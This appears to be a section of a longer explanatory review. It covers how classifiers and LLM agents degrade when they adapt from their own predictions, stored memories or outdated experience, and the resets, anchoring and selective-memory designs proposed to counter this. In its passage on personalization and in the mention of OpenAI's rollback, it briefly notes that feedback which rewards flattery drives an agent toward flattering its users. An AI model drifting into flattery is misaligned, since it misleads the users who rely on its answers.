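Some image classifiers keep adapting after deployment, for example when a camera's pictures become foggy or blurred, which engineers call test-time adaptation. Nobody labels the new pictures, so the classifier usually learns from its own predictions. Each update makes it more confident in the answers it already favours. This can work while most of those answers are right, but mistakes reinforce themselves. Eventually the classifier may assign every picture to one of a few categories, a failure known as collapse.

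In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested leading adaptation methods on runs of 7.5 million pictures whose distortions changed gradually. All but one eventually did worse than the same classifier without adaptation. The damage came from what the methods carried over from earlier pictures. A simple method that adjusts the classifier to each batch of pictures separately, carrying nothing over, raised accuracy on the easiest runs from 34% to 43%. Tent, which makes the same adjustment but also learns from its own predictions, had an accuracy of 4%.

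Newer methods do better, though not always. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) ran many of them on the same benchmark. The table compares the accuracy of three of these methods with that of a frozen classifier, whose weights never change.

| Method | Easy runs | Medium runs | Hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
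| PALM (2025) | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| CMF (2024) | 49.3% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| ROID (2024) | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |

CMF more than doubles accuracy on the medium runs, but on the hard runs, where the frozen classifier gets nearly everything wrong, CMF does even worse. Similarly, a 2025 method called REM raised the accuracy of a stronger type of network from 55% to 66% on the easy runs but lowered it from 15% to 11% on the hard ones. The best methods now clearly beat a frozen model in moderate conditions, but adapting can still lower accuracy when a model's own guesses are poor.

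*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in three methods, including Tent, but its test lasted 256 batches. Press and colleagues had used more than 100,000 batches in each run, and had also found that a shorter benchmark could miss a collapse that a longer one revealed.

### Agents that reuse their own mistakes

Most language-model agents learn without changing the model's weights. They store records of past tasks, or lessons they have written about them, and add the relevant ones to later prompts. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents: one answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples. The table shows how often the agents succeeded under different rules for adding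 more.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| Every task it attempts | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Tasks that a language model judges successful | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| Tasks that pass a check against the correct answer | 39% | 51% | 63% |

On two of the three tasks, an agent that stored everything did worse than one that stored nothing new. Agents tended to repeat what they had done on similar tasks, including their errors, and then stored the repeated errors as further examples.

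How much filtering the records helped depended on how accurate the filter was. With a language model as judge, the driving agent still did worse than if it had learned nothing. The strictest filter did best, but it used correct answers, which a deployed agent seldom has. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had led to poor results. In the network task, this raised accuracy from 63% to 68% when they judged results against the correct answers, but lowered it from 61% to 53% when a language model was the judge.

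Written lessons can be wrong too. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined agents that write an explanation after each failure and read it before trying again. In 16 of 50 simulated household tasks that the agent had failed at least once, it kept writing nearly the same explanation. None of the 121 explanations for those tasks named the right object. One agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its explanations were about a tomato and a microwave.

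When Dixit and colleagues erased the agent's memory before every attempt, it solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try. With its memory intact, it had needed seven and eight attempts. It still failed to solve the other 14 in ten attempts, so false explanations accounted for only a small part of the problem. Most of this evidence comes from GPT-3.5, an old model. The newer GPT-4o mini always named the right object but solved only the same two tasks.

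More detailed feedback may reduce the problem. In three settings where agents learned only whether they had succeeded, Dixit and colleagues classed between 32% and 82% of tasks as stuck. In programming tasks, where agents could see which test had failed, they classed 17% as stuck. The scope of a lesson also matters. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that many lessons helped with similar tasks but harmed performance on others, and that broad, vague lessons did more harm than specific ones.

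*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls self-reinforcing error the central risk of this kind of memory. An agent that wrongly concludes a method never works may not try it again, just as the simulated foragers never returned to a feeding site once their estimate of it had fallen too low.

### Agents that fail to adjust

A record that was correct when an agent stored it can also become harmful later. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents complete a task with a calendar, to-do list or mail service and then do a similar one. In some runs the service changed between the two tasks without warning. For example, it might reverse a priority scale so that 4 was the highest instead of 1. The service still accepted requests in the old form without reporting an error.

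When the service's documentation didn't explain what its values meant, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks. Agents with valid experience always succeeded, but those with outdated experience succeeded only 23% of the time. Using experience therefore raises the average success rate only if the service has changed in fewer than 48% of cases. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded at least 88% of the time, and those with outdated experience at most 49%. Experience then raises the average only if the service has changed in fewer than about a quarter of cases.

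Agents with experience seldom checked whether it was still valid. As the number of earlier tasks rose from one to ten, their success rate after a change to the service fell from 46% to 26%. A learner that wrongly assumes a constant world behaves similarly. Telling agents that the service had been updated barely helped. Asking them to read back what the service had stored and correct any mistakes raised success from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% without it, but more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

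In those tests, the service gave no sign that anything was wrong. Ziwei Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested agents that did get clear signs. Each agent had three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a failure message. The group that worked changed without notice after turn 15 of a 90-turn session, and could change again after turns 40 and 65. The table shows how often four models completed their task after turn 40, depending on what happened at that point.

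| Model | No change | Change back to the first group | Change to a group that had not worked before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Noise doesn't explain these failures, because an agent that tried a different group after each failure would have found the right one almost at once. Instead, three of the models often settled into a fixed routine. DeepSeek's agents tended to commit early to one group and stay with it whether or not it still worked.

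GPT-5.5 did better mainly by hedging, as it kept calling the working tools along with others that failed. After a change to a new group, only about a quarter of its calls went to tools that worked. A fixed policy of calling every group on every turn would succeed in any state, but it would make many unnecessary calls.

Ye then told the agents to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch after a failure. The benchmark's main score is the product of the shares of calls that went to working tools after each possible change. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo's barely changed and Gemini's rose only slightly.

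The instruction in effect sets the learning rate to 1, which suits this benchmark because a working tool never fails by chance. If working tools had a 10% chance of failing on each call, an agent following the instruction would abandon a good tool after ten calls on average. Ye suggests making the tools' reliability random in future tests, which could reveal agents that react too much as well as those that react too little.

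### What an average score hides

In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) survey agents that have fixed weights and adapt only through the record of actions and rewards in their input. They argue that an average score is a poor measure of how well such an agent handles change. In Xu and colleagues' test with poor documentation, for example, if half the services had changed, agents with experience would succeed 61.5% of the time and agents without it 63%. These averages are almost equal, even though the experienced agents would always succeed with unchanged services and usually fail with changed ones.

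An average success rate can also obscure overreaction. Suppose the best way to do a task changes after 80 of 100 attempts. An agent that never adjusts might succeed 95% of the time before the change and 20% afterwards. An agent that changes its method after every chance failure might succeed 80% of the time throughout. Both average 80%, but the first agent needs to respond more to feedback and the second needs to respond less.

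Run and Ding recommend tracking performance over time, including how far it falls after a change and how quickly it recovers. They also suggest adding out-of-date records to an agent's input and measuring how much worse the agent does. A good test should also bring back old conditions, because an agent that quickly forgets everything can do well after one change but badly when the old conditions return, while one that remembers everything may do the reverse. Detecting overreaction requires runs without any change, like Ye's, and a comparison with an agent that gets no feedback shows whether learning was worthwhile.

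### Anchoring learning to a fixed model

Several designs keep a fixed model and let feedback move the system only part of the way from it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, leave the language model frozen and train a small separate program called FABLE. For each user, it learns when the agent should consult its memory, use a tool or ask a question, and how it should present its answers. FABLE predicts a user's feedback as

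predicted feedback = default score − cost of the action + correction for this user

Only the correction changes with feedback. It starts from any preferences the user has stated and moves gradually as ratings come in, so a few noisy ratings have little effect. This is shrinkage toward the agent's default behaviour instead of the middle policy.

In a benchmark covering four kinds of task, FABLE raised the reward by 0.077 over the frozen agent alone, and raised a score for matching the preferred answer length by 0.281. The results were inconclusive on whether it completed more tasks, and the length preferences were artificial. The pull towards the starting point weakens as feedback accumulates, so the design protects against noise better than against bias. If a user consistently rewards flattery, the correction will eventually make the agent's answers more flattering.

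Resetting a model removes accumulated bias along with everything else it has learned. Press and colleagues restored their classifier's original weights after every 1,000 updates. This rule did at least as well as every earlier method they tested, with an accuracy of 49% on the easy runs. But accuracy drops after each full reset. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also points out that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every case.

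Lim and colleagues therefore reset the classifier only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few categories. They start with the layers nearest the output, where errors tend to begin, and reset more layers when the predictions are more concentrated. On the hard runs, ROID's accuracy rose from 12.5% to 15.4% with fixed resets, and to 22.2% with selective resets combined with a method for recovering useful knowledge. When conditions changed at irregular intervals, fixed resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy, while selective resets raised it.

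This method can miss a bias that leaves the predictions well spread, such as one that swaps the labels for cats and dogs. OpenAI's rollback was also a reset, and it too depended on people noticing a problem that the favourable user trial had not revealed. A system that uses only its biased feedback to decide when to reset may never reset.

A fallback can also run alongside the learner. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) reports that continual adaptation made some weather forecasts diverge. The paper pairs an adapting forecaster with a fallback that averages several forecasters, weighting each by its past performance. The first version of the fallback used Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share algorithm.

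Selective memory keeps old evidence only where it still applies. In *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, Maity, Modak and Toso (2026) choose a separate length of history for each quantity the agent estimates. Suppose the baker estimates from the latest Saturdays that average demand is between 102 and 118 loaves, and adding the previous month narrows the range to 108–116. If adding the two months before that gives a range of 100–106, no single average fits all three ranges, so the baker drops those two months. The baker checks Monday sales separately and might still be able to use a whole year of them.

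Maity and colleagues prove that the long-run average loss is at most roughly proportional to √(ε/H), where ε is the share of quantities that can change between periods and H is the number of observations in each period. Halving this limit requires four times as many observations per period, or a quarter as many changes. The result assumes that few quantities change at once, that the agent knows when changes can happen and how many to expect, and that it keeps getting observations about every possible action. An agent that doesn't know when its tools might change lacks much of the information that the result assumes.

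A simpler approach is to keep a reliability score for each tool. *AnyAct* (2026) lowers a tool's score for failures only after collecting enough evidence, so one chance failure doesn't rule the tool out. But it counts any call that reports no error as a success, so it would miss silent failures like those in Xu and colleagues' tests.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) recommends re-estimating a language model's reliability after every known change, and giving older results less weight if changes may happen unannounced. It also recommends continuing to test a model with a low score, because otherwise the system won't detect any improvement.
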